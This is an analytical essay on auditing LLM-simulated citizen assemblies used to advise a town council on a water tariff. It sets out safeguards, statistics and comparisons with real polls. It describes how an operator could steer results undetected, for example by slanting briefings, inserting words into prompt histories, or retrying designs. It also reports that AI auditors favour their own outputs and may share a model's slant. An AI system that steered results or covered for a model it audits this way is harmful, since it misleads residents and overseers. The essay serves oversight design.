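| Pay | The same fixed fee for each critic, whatever they find, from money the trustees hold |
| Early access | The full design, two weeks before the operator seals it |
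| Computing budget | 2,000 runs for each side, after the release of the results |
| Period | Six weeks between the release and the council's vote |
| Publication | No approval needed, but critics must protect personal data in the profiles |

Like the opposing teams of prompt writers, each side's critics should notice faults that the other side misses, but they may all overlook a fault that hurts people who belong to neither side. So the council could reserve some computing time for anyone else who proposes a serious test.

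During the first two weeks, the critics should read the design but not run it on the water question. Otherwise they could see which changes helped their side and ask for those. They could still run it privately with invented profiles, so they should justify each request without relying on the simulated votes.

A six-month review, as in Switzerland, would be excessive for one town's tariff but more sensible for a simulation that a national government plans to use repeatedly.

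### What counts as a finding

Some faults take little judgement to confirm. Anyone can check whether a hash matches or the votes add up. The false proofs that Lewis and colleagues published were just as easy to check.

Disputes about the design need a different kind of evidence. The most useful is a counter-run, in which critics make one disclosed and defensible change and repeat the simulation with the same public seeds. Suppose the invented assembly's official average support is 53%, and the briefing doesn't mention the cost to large families. The critics add one accurate sentence about that cost, and average support over 100 runs falls to 47%. Others can repeat the test, and councillors can decide whether the sentence belongs in the briefing.

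Critics can also keep trying changes until they get the result they want. If defensible changes typically move support by about 5 points in either direction, roughly 27% of them would turn 53% support into a minority. A critic who tried ten independent changes would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that did. If official support were 65%, that chance would be only about 1%.

The critics should register each change before running it and report every attempt. A panel of three should decide whether a change is defensible before anyone sees its effect. Each side could name one member, and both could agree on the chair before the official runs begin.

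A 53% result would seldom survive this scrutiny, and it probably shouldn't. If one in four reasonable changes would reverse a majority, that majority is weak support for a tariff. But a reversal doesn't prove that the operator cheated or that most residents oppose the plan.

### Opponents who test a disagreement together

With counter-runs, each side can end up publishing its favourite run and ignoring the other's. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design or analyse a test together, ideally after agreeing what each possible result would mean.

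In one well-known case, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth or so, at around $100,000, and kept rising for most other people. They concluded that the 2010 questions had distinguished degrees of unhappiness better than degrees of happiness.

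The two sides in the water dispute could do something similar. Supporters might attribute the 53% to concern about drought, and opponents to the missing cost. They could agree on one sentence about drought and one about large families, predict what would happen if each were removed or added, and run every combination. This would show how each sentence affects the simulated vote, but not which briefing is fairer. It would work only if both sides cared about the answer. Kahneman and Killingsworth had scientific reputations to protect, but a household facing a higher bill may only want the plan to fail.

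### Captive critics and endless objections

An operator that chooses or pays its own critics can pick lenient ones and stop hiring anyone who causes trouble. The Swiss certifications show why a council should worry about this, but they don't prove that money caused the failure. The mathematics was difficult, and Scytl also missed the problem in its own security proof.

A fixed fee makes it easier for critics to report that they found nothing, but it gives them little reason to work hard. Rewards for valid findings can help, as in the Swiss programme. The trustees should hold the money and the panel should decide who gets it, because an operator that both paid the rewards and judged the claims could save money by calling every fault trivial.

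Confidentiality terms can also silence critics. The council has a good reason to keep profiles of real people private, but not to keep a slanted prompt secret. It could give the operator five days to reply before a critic publishes. The five days should start with the critic's first report, and further correspondence shouldn't extend them.

Critics can abuse the process as well. Opponents who expect to lose could submit hundreds of objections, many written by a chatbot, to keep the council from voting. The council could limit each side to ten objections, ranked by importance. Each objection would have to name the file at fault and a test that would confirm the problem. The panel would answer within a week, without pausing the six-week period. Only a confirmed mismatch in the records or a successful counter-run could postpone the vote. The council should publish rejected objections too, so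 that residents can see whether the panel dismissed a good one.

### AI auditors that share the slant

A language model could read all 100 debates overnight, so using one as an assistant may appeal to critics with little money. But language models can be poor judges of their own work. In the debates that Jang and colleagues ran, GPT-6-sol rated its own reasoning much higher than other companies' models did. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. This preference grew stronger when the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better.

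An auditor model from another company would not be judging its own work, but it may share the political leanings of the model it audits. If both treat higher water charges as obviously sensible, the auditor may approve a briefing that leaves out the objections.

The critics can test for this by planting slanted sentences in copies of the briefing, for example ten that favour the invented plan and ten that oppose it, all equally obvious to human readers. If the AI auditor catches nine of the opposing sentences but only three of the favourable ones, it probably shares the slant. A gap that large in that direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

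AI auditors are safer for work that people can check, such as finding bugs in the counting code or votes that contradict the speeches before them. They can also flag possible faults in the briefing. The panel shouldn't treat an AI auditor's failure to find bias as evidence that a briefing is fair, especially since specialised AI investigators often missed planted behaviours in the blind audits of model weights.

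### When to cancel a result

Election authorities usually ask whether a fault could have changed the outcome. After the Basel failure, the Federal Chancellery said that the margins were too wide for the uncounted votes to have changed the results, but that the failure had violated the voters' political rights (Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026)). In Austria's 2016 presidential run-off, officials broke the rules for handling nearly 78,000 postal votes, and the winner led by about 31,000. The constitutional court annulled the election, although it had no evidence that anyone had manipulated votes.

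Breaking a rule can be enough to put a very close vote in doubt. In 2026, Basel's cantonal parliament approved a pay package by a single vote, but a member taking part remotely had broken the rules by switching off the camera. According to SRF's *E-Voting-Panne*, the parliament's governing office concluded that the vote was invalid and left the parliament to decide whether to annul it.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, advises editors to consider retracting a paper when they have clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, whether because of honest error or fabrication. Editors don't have to show that the conclusion is false. If a paper is reliable apart from a small error, they can correct it instead. They normally leave a retracted paper online with a notice explaining why they retracted it.

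An annulled simulation, like a retracted paper, can leave its question unanswered, since councillors can debate a water tariff without a simulated vote. An annulled election usually leads to another one because somebody has to hold the office. Comparing an error's effect with the margin, as in elections, is still useful. A briefing error that moves support by two points matters if the result is 51%, but much less if it is 65%. The effect of a custody gap or a hidden run may be impossible to estimate, so the council should annul the result whatever the margin.

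### A ladder of remedies

The council should adopt rules like these before the operator runs anything.

| Remedy | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Correction beside the original figure | A counting or labelling error, or a design fault too small to change the majority | The town's auditor |
| New run with the same design and seeds | The computing centre loaded a wrong file or lost some runs | The trustees |
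| Annulment, which leaves the council with no figure | A custody gap, a hidden run, or a defensible change that reverses the result | The three-person panel |
| Human assembly | The panel annuls the result and councillors still want to know what residents would conclude | The council, or any five of its 13 members |

Councillors who like an annulled result may not want to pay for real people to examine the question, so a minority of councillors should be able to demand it. The operator shouldn't decide on any of these remedies, but it should be able to publish its response.

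The rules have to be settled first because an operator can also use new runs to keep trying until it gets the result it wants. Almost every design has some fault that could justify a repeat. Suppose reasonable designs for the invented water assembly average 48% support, with a standard deviation of 5 points. One design has about a 34% chance of producing a majority. If the operator can revise the design and try again after each of its first two defeats, the chance rises to 72%. Each revision might fix a real fault, and the operator could publish all three attempts without disclosing that it would have stopped at the first success.

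This can happen without any intention to cheat, because people tend to look harder for mistakes in a result that surprises them. The rules should therefore treat a yes and a no alike, and give critics six weeks in either case. If the panel annuls a result because of a fault in the briefing, the council could allow one more simulation with only the briefing corrected, and publish both results. If the panel annuls the second result too, there should be no more simulations on that question.

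Someone may also find a serious fault years after the council has voted. There should be no deadline for marking the simulated figure as withdrawn, just as journals can retract old papers. The tariff would stay in force until councillors changed it, but they should have to debate it again if they cited the simulation as a reason for adopting it.

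## Compare the simulation with real people and limit its use accordingly

Even if critics find no fault in the files, the simulated vote may be far from what residents think. The way to find out is to ask a reference panel of randomly chosen residents, which is the nearest thing to the independent record that a simulation lacks.

### How many people to ask

For a random panel of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ support the plan, the usual 95% margin of error is

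$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 people and support near 50%, the margin is 4.9 points. A margin of 2 points takes about 2,400 people.

Suppose real support for the invented water plan is 48%, the same as in an unsteered simulation. The table shows how often the panel's result would differ from a steered figure by more than the panel's margin of error.

| People on the panel | Margin of error, in points | Exposes a simulated 61% | Exposes 53% | Exposes 51% |
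|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.9 | Over 99% of the time | 52% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | Over 99% | 89% | 47% |
| 2,400 | 2.0 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 84% |

A panel of 400 would almost certainly expose the 61% figure, but it would usually miss a three-point push from 48% to 51%, which is enough for an operator to announce a majority. A panel misses a push equal to its margin of error about half the time, so the council should choose a panel whose margin is well below the smallest push it wants to catch.

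Real panels usually need more people than the formula indicates. Pew Research Center (2023) reported a margin of 1.6 points for a survey of 8,842 Americans, while the formula gives about 1.0. One reason is that Pew invited extra members of small groups and then gave their answers less weight. A panel with the same loss of precision would need about 5,700 people for a 2-point margin.

### Protect the panel too

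How a panel is recruited matters as much as its size. Pew Research Center (2026) found that bogus respondents mainly threaten online polls that people can sign up for themselves. Polls that recruit offline by random sampling are generally immune. A self-selected panel could also include people who let a chatbot answer for them, and the council would then be comparing its simulation partly with chatbot answers.

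Pollsters can also invent the whole panel. In October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data, after FiftyPlusOne examined its raw data and asked for comment (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*). Several major poll aggregators, including the New York Times, had used the firm's numbers. The council should therefore have someone other than the operator run the panel, and let auditors see the raw answers.

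The operator and the pollster should each publish a hash of their results before either sees the other's. Otherwise the operator could tune the simulation to match the panel, or the pollster could adjust its weighting towards the simulation.

The council should compare the panel's answers with the votes that simulated citizens cast before their debate, because nobody on the panel has debated the plan. It can then check the effect of the briefing by giving it to a random half of the panel. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between them is 4.4 points. That is precise enough to show if a briefing that moves simulated citizens by 28 points, as one did in the reactor experiment, hardly moves real people.

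### Simulated Koreans and real ones

In one of the most thorough comparisons of this kind, Jang and colleagues had 640 simulated citizens, balanced by sex, age, education and region, answer eight policy questions from two national surveys of 3,008 and 2,800 people. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on which of six models they used. With their main model, 11% of simulated citizens preferred tax breaks to cash payments for families, compared with 56% of real respondents. Nearly all the simulated citizens preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, but only 61% of real respondents did.

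Guessing 50% for every question would have missed by only about 9 points, partly because the real answers were fairly even. The comparison is also imperfect because real respondents chose from longer lists of options. But when the simulated citizens received the original questionnaires, the main model's average error on the seven comparable questions was still 31 points.

The simulation was no better at showing who disagreed with whom. In 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women, the main model identified the more supportive group correctly 49 times and incorrectly 51 times, with ten ties. The simulation also made similar people answer more alike than they do in reality. On three environmental questions, two real people of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options 4 to 8% of the time, compared with 46 to 47% for two simulated people.

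Basic demographic profiles reduced the main model's average error from 41 points with no profile to 30, but full life stories did no better, with an error of 31. A similar test with simulated Americans gave an error of 33 points. An operator that advertises long biographies should therefore have to show that they make its results more accurate.

### Debates in which nobody had to listen

A reference panel can't show whether the simulated citizens influence one another. Jang and colleagues tested this with a "sealed monologue," a control that any operator could copy. In it, the six citizens from a debate, three on each side, spoke three times but saw only their own earlier speeches.

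In five of six models, the average number of citizens on each side at the end differed by less than 0.5 between the debates, where citizens could see the others' speeches, and the monologues, where they could not. When the main model's citizens chose between protecting the environment and economic growth, an average of 5.7 of the six ended up favouring the environment in both versions. Across the models, 41 to 50% of citizens changed sides in the debates and 39 to 44% in the monologues.

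Judging the quality of the speeches would not have revealed this. Two models from other companies scored the reasoning in the monologues at 2.15 out of 3, slightly higher than the 1.95 they gave the debates. Hearing others made the most difference on the one question that closely divided the main model's citizens. The invented water plan would be a similar question, so its operator should run the control and publish the result. If the monologues also end at 48%, the council shouldn't describe the figure as the outcome of a discussion.

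### A real deliberation that ended elsewhere

The stricter test is whether simulated citizens change their minds as real ones do after deliberating. Jang and colleagues used the 2017 South Korean poll on the Shin-Kori reactors for this test. Among participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. Although these percentages barely changed, many participants moved from undecided to taking a side, as the undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%.

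Support in the simulated panels ended between 31% and 49%, depending on the model. In two models, the debate alone moved support by 18 points, while the real session had moved it by a tenth of a point. All six models correctly named the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, but their simulations didn't reproduce it. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the real result.

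A further experiment may help to explain the mismatch. The researchers gave each simulated citizen an argument against its current position and varied only the argument's stated source. When the argument was presented as the citizen's own previous statement, 81 to 93% switched sides, compared with 36 to 91% when no source was given and 10 to 57% when it was attributed to another participant. The simulated citizens gave less weight to arguments attributed to others and more to those presented as their own. An operator could exploit this by inserting a few words into the record of what each citizen had said before, so auditors need the full prompts for every turn.

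The test was harsh in some ways. The simulated citizens had three rounds of short speeches instead of three days with experts and moderators, and each profile contained only five facts. The models also got some of the initial differences between groups right, putting them in the correct order in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than five points. A more detailed simulation might do better, but its operator would have to show that by comparing it with another real deliberation. Even the Shin-Kori panel, with about 470 people, has a margin of error of about 4.5 points on the final percentage.

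### Three American surveys

Pew Research Center gave its simulated respondents far more information. Its *Methodology* (2026) describes building a digital twin of each person who had answered a real survey, using a profile that included demographics, past votes and 71 variables from an earlier political survey. GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, added observations about the person. The twin then answered one question at a time, in the same order as the person, and could see its previous answers. Pew did this for three surveys from January to April 2026, with 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people.

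*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports an average error of 12 percentage points, with larger errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Some simulated answers were nearly unanimous when the public was divided. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of simulated twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42% of real people.

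The simulation also missed a change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, but was 46% among the twins both times. Actual approval had last been that high in February 2025. A council that simulates its residents after a burst water main or a steep bill may likewise get the opinions they held a year earlier.

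Choosing the better model is difficult. On the January survey, Pew Research Center found an average error of 11.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-5.1, but the two did well on almost entirely different questions. Opus estimated support for legal abortion at 62%, close to the real 60%, while GPT estimated 48%. On whether most big national issues have clear solutions, GPT's estimate was within a point of the real figure and Opus's was off by about 30 points. An operator that chose between them after seeing the results could have reported either majority or minority support for legal abortion.

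Pew is known for its surveys of people, and it built twins to see where simulation goes wrong, not to minimize error. It acknowledges that asking a model directly for a population's percentages is generally more accurate. But twins have also done poorly in academic tests. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with twins built from their answers to over 500 questions. Across 19 preregistered studies and 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people's, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no personal information.

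### The best evidence in favour

Simulated voters came much closer in the 2026 US Senate elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports forecasts for 14 competitive races, fixed five weeks before the vote so the model couldn't have seen the results. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 profiles and had GPT-6-sol estimate how each person would vote. They compared the forecasts with preliminary returns, using a measure of typical error that penalises large misses. The forecasts missed the gap between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same date. The simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polls picked 10.

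Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races are too few to settle which method is better. Its figures are also more favorable to simulation than they look. An error in the gap between two parties is about twice the error in either party's share, so an 8.3-point error in the gap corresponds to roughly 4 points in a candidate's share, about a third of the average error in Pew's surveys.

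But the simulation also relied on real voters, because the researchers had calibrated its profiles to the 2024 election and to Pew's figures on party identification. Someone's party predicts their vote for a senator much better than their opinion of a new water tariff. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports earlier experiments in which simulated answers came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, the simulated answers were off by as much as 12.8 points. Using 5,000 simulated people instead of 500 only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

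Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) also lists 23 questions in the January survey on which at least one model came within five points, ranging from retirement accounts to tariffs. Park and colleagues' interview-based agents came fairly close to matching people's survey answers as often as the people matched their own two weeks later. That is probably the strongest academic result, but a simulation can match most individuals and still get the total wrong if its mistakes mostly go the same way. StatSocial, which sells simulated surveys, claims an average error of 3.3 points in *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*, but this is marketing, not an independent test.

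The simulations' errors don't run in a consistent direction, so no single correction, such as shrinking every simulated difference between groups, would fix them all. Verasight found that its simulated voters understated the differences between groups, while Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that Pew's tended to exaggerate them.

### A small push disappears inside a large error

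The power table assumed that an unsteered simulation would match the public exactly. In practice, the gap between a simulation and a panel has three parts:

$$\text{gap} = b + s + e$$

Here $b$ is the simulation's unintentional error on that question, $s$ is any deliberate distortion, and $e$ is the panel's sampling error. A larger panel reduces only $e$. Even if every resident were on the panel, the auditors would learn only the sum $b + s$, not how much of it was deliberate.

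A rough calculation suggests that an operator could pass off a 13-point distortion as ordinary error. If honest errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and average 12 points in size, their standard deviation is about 15 points. An honestly run simulation would then miss the real figure by 13 points or more about 39% of the time. So if the operator reported 61% support and a panel finds 48%, the council learns that the simulation was wrong but has little reason to suspect cheating.

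If the auditors accepted a 5% risk of accusing an honest operator, they would have to ignore any gap below about 29 points. An operator who deliberately shifted the result by five points would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. If the average honest error were 3.3 points, as StatSocial claims, the same shift would set off an alarm only 23% of the time.

An operator that tilts the result can make the simulation look more accurate. If the water assembly would show 42% support without interference and real support is 48%, adding six votes will make the result match the panel's.

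Auditors can look for a push that favours the same side on many questions, since honest errors should partly cancel out. They would need about 71 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a consistent five-point push. But honest errors can also favour one side. The simulated Senate forecasts were 5.7 points too favourable to Republicans on average, and the human polls were 3.8 points too favourable, although nobody has suggested that anyone steered either.

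To detect small deliberate biases in a simulated result, auditors need comparisons in which the simulation's unintentional error appears on both sides and cancels out. For example, they can compare the operator's model with the model it was derived from, or the operator's prompt with 99 alternatives. Comparing the result with a panel of real people helps them judge whether it deserves any weight at all.

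### Three uses and the evidence each needs

The council has to decide what the simulation is for before it can decide whether the simulation is good enough.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Surfacing arguments | A list of real people's reasons on the same question, to show what the simulation missed | Simulated debates produce many reasons for both sides, but a narrower range of views than real assemblies |
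| Advising a human decision | Small errors on recent, similar questions that the operator didn't tune for | Fairly good on party votes and some familiar questions, poor on many others |
| Replacing a human decision | Many real deliberations that ended where the simulation predicted, and a reason for the losing side to accept the result | The reactor simulations ended with the wrong majority |

*Surfacing arguments* is the least demanding use, because a list of arguments can be useful even if the simulated vote is wrong. In the debates that Jang and colleagues ran, the average simulated citizen gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first speech and 4.1 by the end, and 76% gave reasons for both sides. The researchers suggest that this use is more promising than predicting opinion, though they had no record of real people's arguments to compare with the simulated ones.

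A council could make that record itself by asking 60 residents for their reasons before showing them the simulated debate. If they raise 40 distinct points and the simulation contains only 32 of them, the council should check who raised the other eight. If all eight came from tenants, the simulation underrepresents tenants. Steering would mostly mean leaving arguments out, and people at a public hearing can raise the missing ones. The operator should publish the arguments without a vote total, since readers would probably remember the percentage and forget that the simulation was only meant to supply reasons.

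*Advising* requires a percentage accurate enough for the claim the council wants to make. With an average error of 12 points, the same rough calculation as before shows that simulated support would have to reach about 75% before the council could be 95% confident that a real majority agreed. Even that threshold may be too low, given the 98% on trade with China. With StatSocial's claimed error, the threshold would be 57%. In either case, 53% would be too low for the council to announce a majority.

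The invented operator registered a success criterion of coming within five points of the panel on at least six of eight other local questions. This would filter out most poor simulators, since one with Pew's average error would pass only about once in 200 attempts. If a simulator passes, the council may include its results in briefing papers on similar questions, along with its error on those eight. This permission should expire when conditions change, so an operator that passed in January should have to repeat the test after a drought or a change in prices.

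If the council has already paid for a panel on the water plan itself, it should treat the panel's answer as the estimate of current opinion. It can then use the simulation to generate ideas about what might change people's minds, and councillors can explore those ideas at a hearing.

Nobody has shown that these simulations are accurate enough to replace a human decision. Jang and colleagues conclude that their results are a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions. Some critics would object to such a replacement even if the simulation were accurate.

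### Whether a transparent simulation could have authority

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI agent could reliably predict a person's judgements.

Lazar and Manuali's main argument is that democracy has to let people with conflicting interests live together, so the losing side needs a reason to accept defeat. A majority vote provides one, because everybody can understand the rule and see it applied. When a language model produces the outcome, the minority can't inspect the process or rule out outside interference. Lazar and Manuali want procedures for settling conflicts to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and they doubt that language models will ever meet these standards.

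They also value things that people can gain only by taking part. A citizen doesn't develop civic skills by sending an agent, and she doesn't come to see a question from her opponent's side if the agent extrapolates from a survey she filled in beforehand. Real politics also brings out information that was in no one's profile and lets people invent proposals that don't follow from existing opinions.

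Safeguards answer part of the first argument. Anyone can recount 100 simulated votes, and a sealed design and public seeds let outsiders check for interference far better than they could if a model wrote a consensus statement. But the simple rule applies only to the count. If a resident asks why the simulated tenant voted yes, the answer still depends on billions of weights.

Lazar and Manuali concede that AI agents might follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and think the experiment is worth running. People already accept decisions by politicians whose thinking they can't inspect, but voters can question, blame and remove a politician. Removing a model doesn't hold anyone responsible for the tariff.

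Residents might also agree to be bound by the simulation's result, as two people can agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin. This requires only that they consent and the toss is fair, not that the result reflects their interests. A town could reasonably do this for something minor, such as the colour of its recycling bins. For a water tariff, those who expect to lose probably wouldn't consent, and the elected council would have to approve the arrangement for them. The council would then either keep the right to overrule the result, which would make the simulation only advisory, or give away a power that voters lent it.

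How a simulation should be used also depends on the stakes. Lazar and Manuali think equal say and public authorisation matter much more when the state uses force than when someone chooses conversational norms for a chatbot. That leaves some room for Leike's proposal, which began with chatbot answers, but less if the same values go into systems that manage people's benefits or advise governments.

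Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht object to simulated polls for a different reason. They expect silicon sampling to ruin public opinion polling, as the title of their Straits Times article puts it. They point to the 2016 Florida experiment, in which pollsters who started from the same human answers reached different results. If modelling choices matter that much with real answers, a poll without any real answers depends entirely on those choices.

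Human polls have serious problems of their own. The cumulative response rate in Pew Research Center's 2023 survey was 3%, counting people who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out. Human polls also missed the 2026 Senate margins by several points. But real people can still contradict a pollster's expectations, as they did when their approval of Trump fell while the twins' approval stayed at 46%. Simulations also depend on human polls for calibration. If cheap simulated polls drove human ones out of business, their operators would lose the information that keeps them roughly accurate, and nobody would have a human panel to expose the errors.

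Lazar and Manuali see a better role for language models in the informal public sphere, where people learn about issues, argue and hold officials to account. Models could translate documents, help people find information or moderate online discussions. A published list of simulated arguments fits fairly well in that sphere because residents can ignore it.

### Reflection that nobody has done

A council can check a simulated deliberation about water prices by convening residents and seeing what they conclude. The most ambitious simulations would predict what humanity would value after centuries of thought, or what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity might need a "long reflection" of this kind before it takes irreversible steps. No one can check such predictions by convening a panel, because living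 people can report only what they think now or after the days they have available to deliberate.

Researchers often test debates between models on mathematics or logic problems, which have known answers. Jang and colleagues observe that for deliberation "no key exists". An ordinary assembly does produce a human result to compare with the simulation. Long reflection provides neither, so auditors don't know how much error to expect when nobody has tampered with the simulation, and can't say how large a deliberate bias would have to be before anyone noticed.

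Agreement among simulated people who start from opposite views is a poor substitute for comparison with real people, because it may reflect the model rather than what any reasonable person would eventually accept. In the Korean debates, groups that started from opposite positions usually ended close together, but the monologues ended in much the same places as the debates, so the agreement probably came from the model and not from an exchange of reasons. Running the debate for a thousand simulated years might only make the model's position more uniform.

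Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose a simulation is off by one percentage point for each year of human reflection it predicts. If the errors are independent from year to year, they would typically add up to about 10 points after a century. If they are always in the same direction, a view that starts at 20% support could pass 50% after 31 years through error alone. A check against real people over one year might be too imprecise to detect either pattern.

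Researchers could partly test a simulation by following the same people for a decade and checking whether it predicts how their values change. They could also train a model only on text from before 1900 and compare its simulated reflection with the moral changes that followed, such as the spread of women's suffrage. A simulator that failed these tests would be hard to trust over longer periods. Passing would be weaker evidence, because there is only one history to compare with, and predicting how opinion changed doesn't show whether it changed for the better.

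Whoever defines the idealised people would still decide part of the outcome. An institution that wants such a simulation could therefore publish the results under several definitions and use the points where they differ as questions for people to work on. It should put off any step that later generations couldn't undo.
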